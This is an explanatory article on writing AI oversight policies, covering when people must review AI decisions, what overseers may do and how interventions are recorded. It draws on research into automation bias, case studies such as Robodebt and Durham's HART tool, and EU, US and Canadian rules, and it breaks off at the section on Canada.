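# AI oversight policies: when people must review AI, what they may do, and how interventions are recorded

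## What an AI oversight policy is

An AI oversight policy is an organisation's written rules on when people must oversee an AI system, what those people may do, and what they must record. Hospitals, employers, lenders and public agencies use AI systems to read scans, rank applicants, score borrowers and assess claims, and many tell the public that a person oversees the results. The policy makes that oversight the duty of particular members of staff.

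Definitions of human oversight differ mostly in emphasis, and all of those cited here combine watching a system with the ability to act. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence how the system operates or what effects it has. The draft international standard *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines it as "human control and monitoring". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight is deliberate, so somebody has to assign it and train people for it, and that its purpose is to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The paper judges oversight effective if it makes harms less likely or less severe. EU law also requires that overseers of high-risk systems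 be able to act. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces part of the EU's AI Act, lists what they must be able to do, including disregarding, overriding or reversing an output and stopping the system.

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 recommendations a day from an AI system that assesses claims, 850 to approve and 150 to refuse. Forty of the 1,000 are wrong, and nobody at the office knows in advance which ones. A caseworker who agreed with every recommendation would be right 960 times a day but would let all 40 errors through. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and don't estimate how real systems perform.

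### Use, monitoring and good intentions

A caseworker who reads an AI system's recommendation and then decides the claim is a user of the system. Overseeing the system is a separate job, which involves watching for harm it might cause and stepping in to prevent it. Gaube and colleagues treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can combine. Sterz and colleagues warn that combining them can create conflicts between the goals of the user's job and those of oversight. For example, a caseworker whose manager counts closed claims has a reason to accept the recommendation and move on. If the office wants that caseworker to oversee the system as well, it should explicitly assign the oversight role and allow time for it.

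Technical monitoring supplies information about a system, such as its error rate or response time. An office has monitoring but no oversight if nobody who watches the dashboard may correct a recommendation or restrict the system. Researchers differ on whether monitoring and engineering work can count as oversight. Sterz and colleagues exclude performance monitoring and engineering decisions, even when an overseer does that work. Gaube and colleagues count a developer who watches for drift (a change in a model's performance over time) and retrains the system as an overseer. The broader definition suits a policy better because some faults show up only across hundreds of cases, and somebody needs the authority to act on them.

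A general AI ethics statement is easier to distinguish from an oversight policy. An office can commit itself to fair and human-centred AI without telling caseworkers whether to hold back a particular refusal letter. An outsider could check whether reviewers had examined the cases that an oversight policy required them to examine, but could not check the general commitment in that way. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, observes that many organisations deploy automated systems without clear protocols on when people must intervene.

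### What "human in the loop" leaves open

Organisations often describe their oversight with the phrase "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the human in the loop prevents unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the human gives feedback that is used to train the model further. A company whose staff correct outputs to improve its next model can therefore truthfully say it has humans in the loop, even if none of them can stop a wrong decision.

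Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the "in the loop" metaphor obscures more than it explains when people apply it to decision systems. They separate an information loop from a control loop. Someone who keeps a colleague "in the loop" passes on news and normally expects no action in return. In a control loop, such as one for a remote robot, an operator receives sensor readings and sends back instructions. A claimant who hears that the benefits office keeps a human in the loop cannot tell which kind of loop it is, who the human is, what that person sees, when they can step in, or whether stepping in has any effect. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) similarly argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers should regulate the whole system of people and machines instead of just placing a person inside it.

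Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep these terms but define them by cause and effect. They define a person as *in* the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, and *on* the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent or change them. They argue that the human's role changes in kind, not just in degree, between "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human vetoes it in time", which a well-known scale of automation levels places next to each other.

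A policy writer can test this by asking what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office goes home ill. Refusals that need the caseworker's signature will wait, but refusals that go out at five o'clock unless someone objects will still be sent.

Timing also matters, and Baum and Laux judge it by whether the person can act before an output takes effect. A reviewer who checks the day's refusals before the evening post can still spare a claimant a wrong letter. If the check happens the following week, the reviewer can change only how the system handles later claims. An organisation can also set limits before the system runs, for instance by barring it from recommending refusal on certain kinds of claim. Baum and Laux think such limits may stay workable for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, even when they act too fast for anyone to follow.

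A gate or a switch guarantees little by itself. For example, a required signature is a gate even if the signer never opens the file. Baum and Laux therefore treat human oversight in the legal sense as requiring that the overseer not only have a place in the process but also be prepared and able to intervene effectively.

### The task layer and the oversight layer

Gaube and colleagues divide the whole arrangement into two layers. The *task layer* contains the work that the organisation wants done, along with the AI system, any people who use it and the procedures around them. The *oversight layer* contains the work of overseeing, which has its own goals, staff and organisation, and often its own software. Overseers receive information from the task layer and intervene in it.

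One of their examples is a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for acute haemorrhage (sudden bleeding) in head CT scans. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency clinician interprets the scan and decides on treatment. All of this belongs to the task layer, as do the clinical protocols and the imaging software. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits decisions and a clinical safety officer watches for drift. They rely on software that records diagnoses for audit and on time the hospital sets aside for review.

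The oversight layer usually needs dividing further. *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs before they cause harm. *Systemic oversight* deals with patterns across many cases, such as a tool that does worse for one group of patients, and can lead to changes in the tool or in how people work with it. *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual obligations. At every level the overseers go through the same cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Then they monitor again, because the intervention may have changed the situation. For the head scans, the cycle looks roughly like this:

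| Step | Real-time oversight | Systemic oversight | Compliance oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The radiologist compares the tool's output with the scan | The safety officer and senior clinicians study error trends, overrides and incident reports | Compliance officers and regulators read audit findings and incident notifications |
| Assess risk | Could this error harm this patient? | Does the error recur, and how widely could it do harm? | Does the failure breach the approved use or exceed the permitted risk? |
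| Decide | The radiologist decides to override the tool | A governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups | Officials apply formal procedures and legal mandates |
| Intervene | The radiologist changes the report | The clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor | Officials can order retraining, restrict the tool or withdraw its certification |

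The levels depend on each other. A radiologist who keeps correcting the same kind of error protects their own patients, but other patients benefit only if someone who can restrict the tool learns of the pattern. The last column also extends beyond any internal policy. A hospital cannot write rules for its regulator, but it can decide who on its staff gathers the evidence and who reports it.

The evidence for this framework is still modest. After it grew out of a research seminar in 2025, groups of the co-authors filled in a template based on it for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found that the exercise exposed unclear responsibilities and hidden dependencies, which is decent evidence that the template helps people ask useful questions. They did not measure whether organisations that use it let fewer errors through.

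The radiology example also has a gap, because the hospital has fixed rules for escalating critical findings but lets the radiologist decide whether to accept, reject or ignore the tool's output. Gaube and colleagues themselves list ambiguity about when intervention is required among the risks of real-time oversight. Wide discretion may well be right for a specialist reading a scan, but an office that has to sort 1,000 recommendations a day needs firmer rules, at least for deciding which ones a person will look at.

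### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A written policy can largely secure the overseer's power and supply of information, but it can only support their attention and motives.

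*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or actions that managers ignore by default. The benefits office can establish much of this power by rule, though engineers still have to make the controls work. It can give reviewers the authority to replace a recommendation, set up their computer accounts to allow this, and forbid managers to reinstate the system's answer without giving a reason.

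*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. The office can guarantee that a reviewer sees the claimant's documents as well as the recommendation, has had training, and gets a minimum time for each case. These measures do not guarantee understanding, because a reviewer can still misread a document.

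*Self-control* means that the overseer can choose any of the available courses of action and carry it out. Lack of sleep can destroy it, and so can a monotonous job. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. Shorter shifts and more varied work should help, but rules can't guarantee that the overseer will pay attention.

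*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to the interests of the people affected. A racist overseer of a university admissions system who deliberately overwrites the high rankings of people of colour fails this condition. That overseer may have all the power, knowledge and self-control that the role requires, and uses them to do harm. Sterz and colleagues find little direct equivalent of this condition in the AI Act, which deals with actions more than motives. Employers have some influence over intentions, for example by dropping targets that reward quick agreement. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops about the design of oversight work, concludes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests or ill intent, but that motivating work could make suitable intentions more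 likely.

These conditions come from conceptual analysis rather than an experiment, and they depend heavily on what "sufficient" and "fitting" mean. Sterz and colleagues leave those words vague on purpose, because a factory and an admissions office need different things. The outcome measure in Gaube and colleagues' definition helps settle how much is enough. The benefits office can use the four conditions to design its reviewers' jobs, but to find out whether the design is good enough, it has to count how many of the 40 wrong recommendations its reviewers correct.

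### Three questions for the policy

Whoever writes the policy has to settle when oversight is required, what overseers may do, and what they record.

An AI oversight policy specifies when people must act by setting triggers, which are stated conditions that make human review or another oversight step mandatory. For example, "A reviewer examines every recommendation to refuse before the letter goes out" contains a trigger. At the benefits office, it would send 150 cases a day to reviewers and leave the 850 approvals unexamined. That may or may not be a good rule, but the office can see what it has chosen. "Staff review recommendations where appropriate" contains no trigger, because two caseworkers can read it differently and both be following it. A trigger doesn't have to concern a single case. The draft European standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has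 separate provisions for retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Public consultation on the draft ran until October 2026, so the details may change.

Overseers will rarely all have the same authority. An *override* replaces one output with a person's decision. A *suspension* stops the system, or one of its uses, until someone with authority allows it to restart. A caseworker might be allowed to override a single refusal but not to suspend the system for every claimant. Someone must be able to suspend it, and the caseworker must know who that is.

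Records are the easiest of the three to neglect, because the software already keeps some. The *system log*, the automatic record of inputs, outputs and events, may show that a recommendation to refuse became an approval at 10.14. To learn what the reviewer had read and why the reviewer disagreed, the office needs an *intervention record*. The draft standard's chapter on documentation covers instructions for use and technical documentation, so an organisation will probably have to design its own form. The form needs careful design because, as Sterz and colleagues point out, overseers who must file a report after each override may leave a wrong output alone if they fear they cannot justify changing it. A form that asks for reasons only when a reviewer disagrees would add to that pressure and miss most of the reviewer's work. Without a record, the office cannot distinguish a reviewer who studied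 a claim and rightly left the recommendation unchanged from one who never opened the file, because the outcome is the same.

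## Why written oversight fails without operating rules

Official policies often require human oversight without specifying when people must review AI, what they may do, or how their interventions are recorded. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and concluded that they rest on the unchecked assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Some of the failures behind that conclusion come from missing rules, which an organisation can write. Others come from how people respond to a machine's advice, which rules do much less to change.

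### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green looked for official mandates and guidance on human oversight of algorithms in the public sector. Green searched recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, academic and news articles, and documents about two disputed kinds of risk assessment in the United States. One gives courts scores to use in criminal cases, and the other helps child-welfare staff in Allegheny County decide which families to investigate. Of the 41 documents, 23 were laws or bills, eight gave guidance and ten concerned the risk assessments. Green read each one for its central principle and sorted them into three groups.

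The largest group, 20 laws and bills, restricts decisions made "solely" by automated means. The most notable example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Twelve of these laws and bills also let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision. Another 14 documents stress that officials may still depart from the algorithm's advice. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input. Together, these seven suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information, but none gives a standard for telling whether a particular reviewer meets these requirements.

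Green's first finding is that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. An agency can escape a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having a person nominally sign off. A right to human intervention after a decision helps only those who know about it and have the means to use it, and by then the decision has already harmed them. Officials in most high-stakes settings already have discretion, but they often misjudge the algorithm. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and American judges who overrode risk scores often made decisions worse. Explanations meant to help reviewers understand an algorithm's output can lead them to trust wrong recommendations more.

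The second finding is that oversight policies legitimise flawed tools. If a human safeguard appears to correct the errors, an agency can adopt a system that it would otherwise have to improve or abandon. Blame also shifts from the leaders who chose the system and the companies that supplied it to the staff who operate it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed careless investigators, despite having also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

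Green finds similar reasoning in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts how likely a defendant is to be arrested within two years. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the tool's errors, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score has no use if it may not alter any sentence, and that if it does alter sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

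The two findings don't have equally firm support. Green found the documents by searching rather than by drawing a sample, and about a quarter of them concern the American risk assessments, so the proportions may not hold for oversight policies in general. Reading policies also can't establish that people fail at oversight. Green relies on separate studies of people using algorithms for that, including several that Green co-wrote, and those studies don't all agree. In Allegheny County, for instance, staff overrode many of the screening tool's errors.

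### Proof before adoption

Green's alternative, *institutional oversight*, puts the main check before an agency adopts a system, and it has two stages.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report to justify the system. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the agency assesses how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task. A trustworthy algorithm can largely take over decisions that need little discretion, and an untrustworthy one should not be used for decisions that need a lot. In mixed cases, people decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. The benefits office might reach different answers for different parts of the same claim, because comparing declared income with a fixed threshold needs little discretion and assessing undocumented hardship needs a lot.

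Green also wants evidence about how people use the system. The agency or its supplier would test it first with lay volunteers, then with practitioners in a laboratory. The agency would use it only if it improved decisions and reviewers could do what the agency expected of them. Monitoring would continue after launch because people can change how they use a system over time, as judges have with risk scores.

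In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Throughout, the agency bears the burden of proof and must assume that human oversight will not work until it has evidence to the contrary.

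A private employer doesn't have to satisfy a city council, but it can still do most of the first stage. The benefits office could test caseworkers on old claims with known answers and launch its system only if they decide more claims correctly with the recommendations than without them.

### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a caseworker might let an approval through without noticing that a document is missing. It can also lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice against the evidence. For example, a caseworker might sign a refusal for excess income when a payslip in the file shows income below the limit.

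In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured the effect in 27 radiologists (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). Each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images, after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

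| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow suggestions that put a mammogram in too high a category.

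The percentages don't transfer to other workplaces. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but notes that the AI system was simulated. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, compared with 4% at the benefits office. A lower error rate might not make reviewers any better at catching errors, because vigilance declines when failures are rare, as the EDPS warns. The table also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, not assisted reading with unassisted reading, so part of each gap may come from right suggestions helping readers.

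AI systems have changed a great deal since 2023, but the effect still appears in newer experiments, at least among less experienced people. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each resident saw one of two versions of each case, with an estimate that either matched or contradicted expert opinion. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a matching estimate and 45.3% of cases with a misleading one. In the malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%.

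The results of advanced residents, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast radiology, barely changed (90.7% and 89.3%). They did much better than the very experienced radiologists did in 2023, and the design may explain some of the difference. The residents read written descriptions instead of images, and the misleading estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the matching ones, so an experienced reader could probably tell that something was wrong. Advanced residents gave the misleading estimates a median confidence of 1 out of 5, while early-stage residents gave them 3. With ten people in each group, the study is too small to establish how far experience protects a reviewer, but its results are a reason for employers not to assign reviewing to their newest staff.

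Reviewers trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, could consult ChatGPT on six fictional cases. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free advice.

Effort also affects whether reviewers correct an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. An office can expect the same from its reviewers if they can agree with one click but must fill out a two-page form to disagree.

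### What happened inside organisations

In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north of England, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they often followed the tool's recommendation, and calls this a classic case of automation bias.

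The evidence does not fully support that label. The EDPS gives no figure for how often officers followed HART, and frequent agreement would be fine if HART was usually right. The EDPS also does not describe what guidance officers had on departing from a score, so a lack of stated grounds is only a possible cause. Durham could have settled the matter by having officers record their own assessment before they saw the score, then counting how often the score changed their minds and checking whether those changes were improvements.

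More than 30 employers spoke voluntarily to the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded in *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026) that many employers with automated recruitment were probably letting the software make some decisions by itself. Most of the employers thought the software only supported their managers.

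The ICO chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager whose software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager can read every candidate's answers and was trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person makes the final click. It considers human involvement meaningful only if someone can really influence the decision before it applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Candidates for the same job can therefore be treated very differently, because the manager may weigh one person's answers but reject another effectively on the score alone.

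This employer had an instruction to review everyone, but apparently nothing stopped a manager from rejecting a candidate whose answers nobody had read. Such rejections are hard to avoid when there are many applications. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Reading them all at five minutes each would take 833 hours, or about 22 weeks of full-time work for one person. Employers buy these tools to save that time, and the ICO found that efficiency and human involvement conflicted most noticeably when employers rejected people.

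The ICO's findings describe how employers make decisions. The ICO did not conduct an audit or study outcomes, so its findings can't be used to estimate how many good candidates the employers lost. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than others, so practice elsewhere could be worse.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Client advisers had the formal authority to override a classification, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when and how to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A whole committee can also lack power. In 2020, the external advisory group for Ofqual, the English exam regulator,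 could not change the regulator's use of its grading algorithm.

### Failures that a rule could prevent

Most of these failures correspond to a particular gap in the rules. The rules in the table are examples, and none of the organisations has tested them.

| Missing rule | What happened | A rule that would help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A hiring manager rejected low scorers at a glance | The software blocks a rejection until the manager has opened the candidate's answers | The manager opens the answers without reading them |
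| Time | Polish advisers had too many cases | The employer caps each reviewer's daily cases | Reviewers agree quickly and finish early |
| Power | Some Polish managers discouraged or prohibited overrides | Managers may not forbid or penalise an override that meets the stated grounds | Reviewers still worry about being wrong |
| Grounds | Polish advisers did not know when to override | The policy lists the kinds of evidence that justify an override | A case arises that the list does not cover |
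| Record | Employers could not consistently show how they limited managers' reliance on scores | Reviewers note what they examined, whether or not they agree with the system | Reviewers paste in a stock phrase |

Every entry in the last column depends on what a reviewer thinks or intends, or on a case that nobody foresaw. Software can require a reviewer to open a file, and a supervisor can count cases and check forms, but neither can make the reviewer weigh the evidence. In the mammography experiment, for example, the radiologists had the images and gave their own ratings, so they had both the information and the authority to disagree, but many still went along with wrong suggestions.

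Loyalty to the employer is also hard to regulate. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on how 1,400 professionals used AI advice in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that feature. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. If a rule only required such reviewers to use their judgement, they would apply the same preferences.

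An employer's own performance targets can undermine a requirement that staff review a system's output. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many processed notices without a proper review. The government could have dropped the targets. The review requirement could do little as long as managers wanted speed more than accuracy.

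A review rule can't make up for a bad system either. If Detroit's facial recognition was wrong 96% of the time, a careful investigator would have had to reject nearly every match, and the sensible remedy was to stop using it. Green argues that when a system leaves out something essential to the decision, an agency should fix or drop it instead of hoping that reviewers will fill the gap.

### The dispute over individual review

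Green doubts that reviewing individual outputs should be the main safeguard, and some financial regulators have similar doubts. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered retaining overall accountability more important than such review. Their view carries weight because of who they are, but it is not evidence that review fails. An executive who answers for a lending system still has to find out when it goes wrong, and checking individual loans is one of the few ways to do so.

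Green's case rests partly on a mismatch that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Organisations install automation because it does a job better than people, and then ask those people to check it. Judging whether an algorithm's prediction is sound can be harder than making a prediction from scratch. The figures for the benefits office illustrate how little room this leaves. Reviewers who corrected half of the 40 errors would save 20 decisions, but if they also spoiled 21 of the 960 correct recommendations, or about 2%, the office would make more mistakes than if it had left the system alone. (A wrong refusal may of course do more harm than a wrong approval, so the count is not the whole story.)

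The EDPS accepts much of this. It also warns against using reviewers to compensate for a defective system, and describes human oversight as one of several complementary safeguards. But it maintains that oversight can help if reviewers have enough time, relevant expertise, clear information and training that includes examples of the system's failures, and if they can override the system without fearing the consequences. It also recommends regular external audits to check how much reviewers depend on the system. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat effective oversight as achievable, and combine the review of single outputs with systemic oversight.

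Some experimental evidence suggests that better conditions help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

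That is a useful gain, though the interval means it could be very small. The traffic light worked by showing physicians where to look, and the researchers produced it by averaging the ratings of three other language models. An office can copy the method only if it has a second source that is reasonably good at spotting the first system's errors. Someone would also have to find out what reviewers do when the light is wrongly green.

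Green says that how far design can improve oversight is an open empirical question, and mentions another promising technique, in which reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. So the evidence against case-by-case review is strongest where an organisation shows people a recommendation and does little else, and it doesn't establish that every form of review will fail. The EDPS's case studies mostly describe organisations that lacked one or more of its conditions. This makes the conditions look necessary, but the studies give little indication of how many errors reviewers catch when an organisation meets all of them.

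The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because they use "human oversight" differently. Green means a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular output. The audits that the EDPS recommends, and the systemic oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe, fall outside that definition and resemble the monitoring that Green wants after a system's launch. The remaining dispute is mostly about the burden of proof. Green would keep a system out of use until the agency had shown that its reviewers could oversee it. The EDPS focuses on how to make oversight work, although it also says that evidence should drive the design.

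Green's argument is stronger where people could lose money, liberty or a job. Before launch, the benefits office can use old claims to measure how many errors its caseworkers catch. After launch, it will not know which of the day's recommendations are wrong, and it will have reorganised its staff around the system. But a good trial result can fade once caseworkers get used to the system or the queue grows, so approval before launch can't replace the later checks that the EDPS wants.

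Proper review takes time, which uses up some of the savings that made the system attractive, and an organisation may find that it can't afford both the system and the review. Instead of carrying out a sham review, UK employers in that position can lawfully treat such hiring decisions as automated and do so openly, so that candidates at least know that software rejected them. The ICO allows this provided that employers apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

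## Which systems and decisions must be overseen

An organisation should require oversight of any AI system whose output decides, or helps to decide, something that matters to a person. The amount of oversight needed depends on the harm a wrong output could do. The law also requires oversight of certain other categories, and an internal policy can add to the legal requirements but not relax them.

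### From a list of AI uses to a form of oversight

Deciding what to oversee starts with a list of every AI use. Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known as memorandum M-25-21, requires most US federal agencies to update such a list at least once a year and publish a version of it. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for the agencies. The list should have an entry for each use rather than each product, because one team may use a chatbot to tidy up meeting notes while another uses it to draft refusal letters.

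The list should also include ordinary rule-based software. M-25-21 excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, but Canada's federal directive covers them if they assist or replace someone's judgement. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared income records, which doesn't require machine learning. Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists data matching for officers among the activities the directive covers.

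Next, for each use, the organisation asks whether the output makes or influences a decision. The Canadian guide counts any score, recommendation or summary that an officer sees while deciding, even if the officer has the final say. It includes a tool that sorts applications by complexity using criteria the machine worked out, but not one that sorts them by age and province under rules set in law. A tool can also influence a decision when nobody thinks of it as an assessment tool. M-25-21 presumes that translation is high-impact if the conversation directly informs a decision. If a translation tool at the benefits office turned "I stopped work in March" into "I started work in March", the claimant could lose the claim.

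The third step is to rate each use for severity, reversibility, scale and autonomy. A wrong refusal can leave a claimant without rent money. The office can pay the arrears after an appeal, but it cannot undo an eviction. The system recommends 150 refusals a day, so one fault could affect many people before anyone noticed. To rate autonomy, the office asks what happens if staff do nothing. The worst of the four ratings should set the tier, because in an average a small caseload could offset an irreversible harm. A tool that helps decide whether to take a child into care needs close oversight even if staff use it only twice a year.

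The fourth step is to check the legal categories, which can raise a tier but should never lower it. The organisation can then assign a form of oversight. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* supports grading oversight by risk, though neither the EDPS nor the three regimes below prescribe this particular scheme:

| Form of oversight | When it fits | Example at the benefits office |
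|---|---|---|
| Review before effect | A wrong output could do serious or lasting harm, and there is time to check it | Recommendations to refuse a claim |
| Live monitoring with power to stop | The system acts too fast for individual checks, and harm could build up | A chatbot that answers claimants' questions about deadlines |
| Later audit | Errors are minor and the office can put them right | A tool that sorts incoming email by topic |
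| None | The output affects no decision about anyone | A tool that tidies the minutes of staff meetings |

One system may need two forms of oversight. A benefits office might review refusals before they take effect and audit approvals afterwards, since a wrong approval rarely leaves anyone destitute, although having to repay the money later may cause the claimant hardship. Uses that need no oversight should stay on the list of AI uses, because staff find new purposes for existing tools, and those may need oversight.

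### The EU's high-risk categories

The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk in two ways. Annex III covers stand-alone systems intended for particular uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as toys and medical devices. Providers can exempt some Annex III systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but the law firm Cooley notes that providers must still register these systems in an EU database.

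The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in products. Cooley attributes the first delay mainly to technical standards arriving late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

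According to Modulos, which sells AI governance software, a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. If a public authority uses the system, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed. An EU benefits office could therefore go several years without the Act requiring it to oversee an existing system, which is one reason to set an internal timetable for oversight rather than follow the legal one.

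A human signature does not take a system out of the high-risk category under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, this is because a person's involvement cannot change the purpose or area for which a provider intends a system. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The Commission's position avoids the loophole that Green found in restrictions on "solely" automated decisions, which an agency can escape with a nominal sign-off.

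The draft also treats linked systems as one if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. The benefits office could not avoid the category by buying separate tools to extract a claimant's income, score the claim and recommend the result.

These guidelines are not final. The Commission says in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

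### The US "high-impact" test

M-25-21, which applies to federal agencies, defines AI as high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is used for any of a long list of purposes, including decisions on federal benefits, hiring for federal jobs, medical diagnosis and police risk assessments. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. As in the EU draft, a system can be high-impact even if a person oversees it.

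The words "principal basis" leave room for argument, because an agency can argue that the output was only one factor among several. The hiring manager in the ICO's example, who barely glanced at candidates rated red, could sincerely have said the same. An internal policy can close this gap by defining the term by what staff do, regardless of their job descriptions. If staff reject nearly everyone the system rates poorly, the rating is a principal basis for rejection.

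For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment and complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews. They must also monitor the system, train its operators, offer human review and appeals where appropriate, and collect feedback. Human oversight must be "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable, but each agency sets its own operating rules for that oversight.

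Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. M-25-21 replaced an earlier memorandum, M-24-10, so anyone relying on it should check for later changes.

### Canada's impact levels

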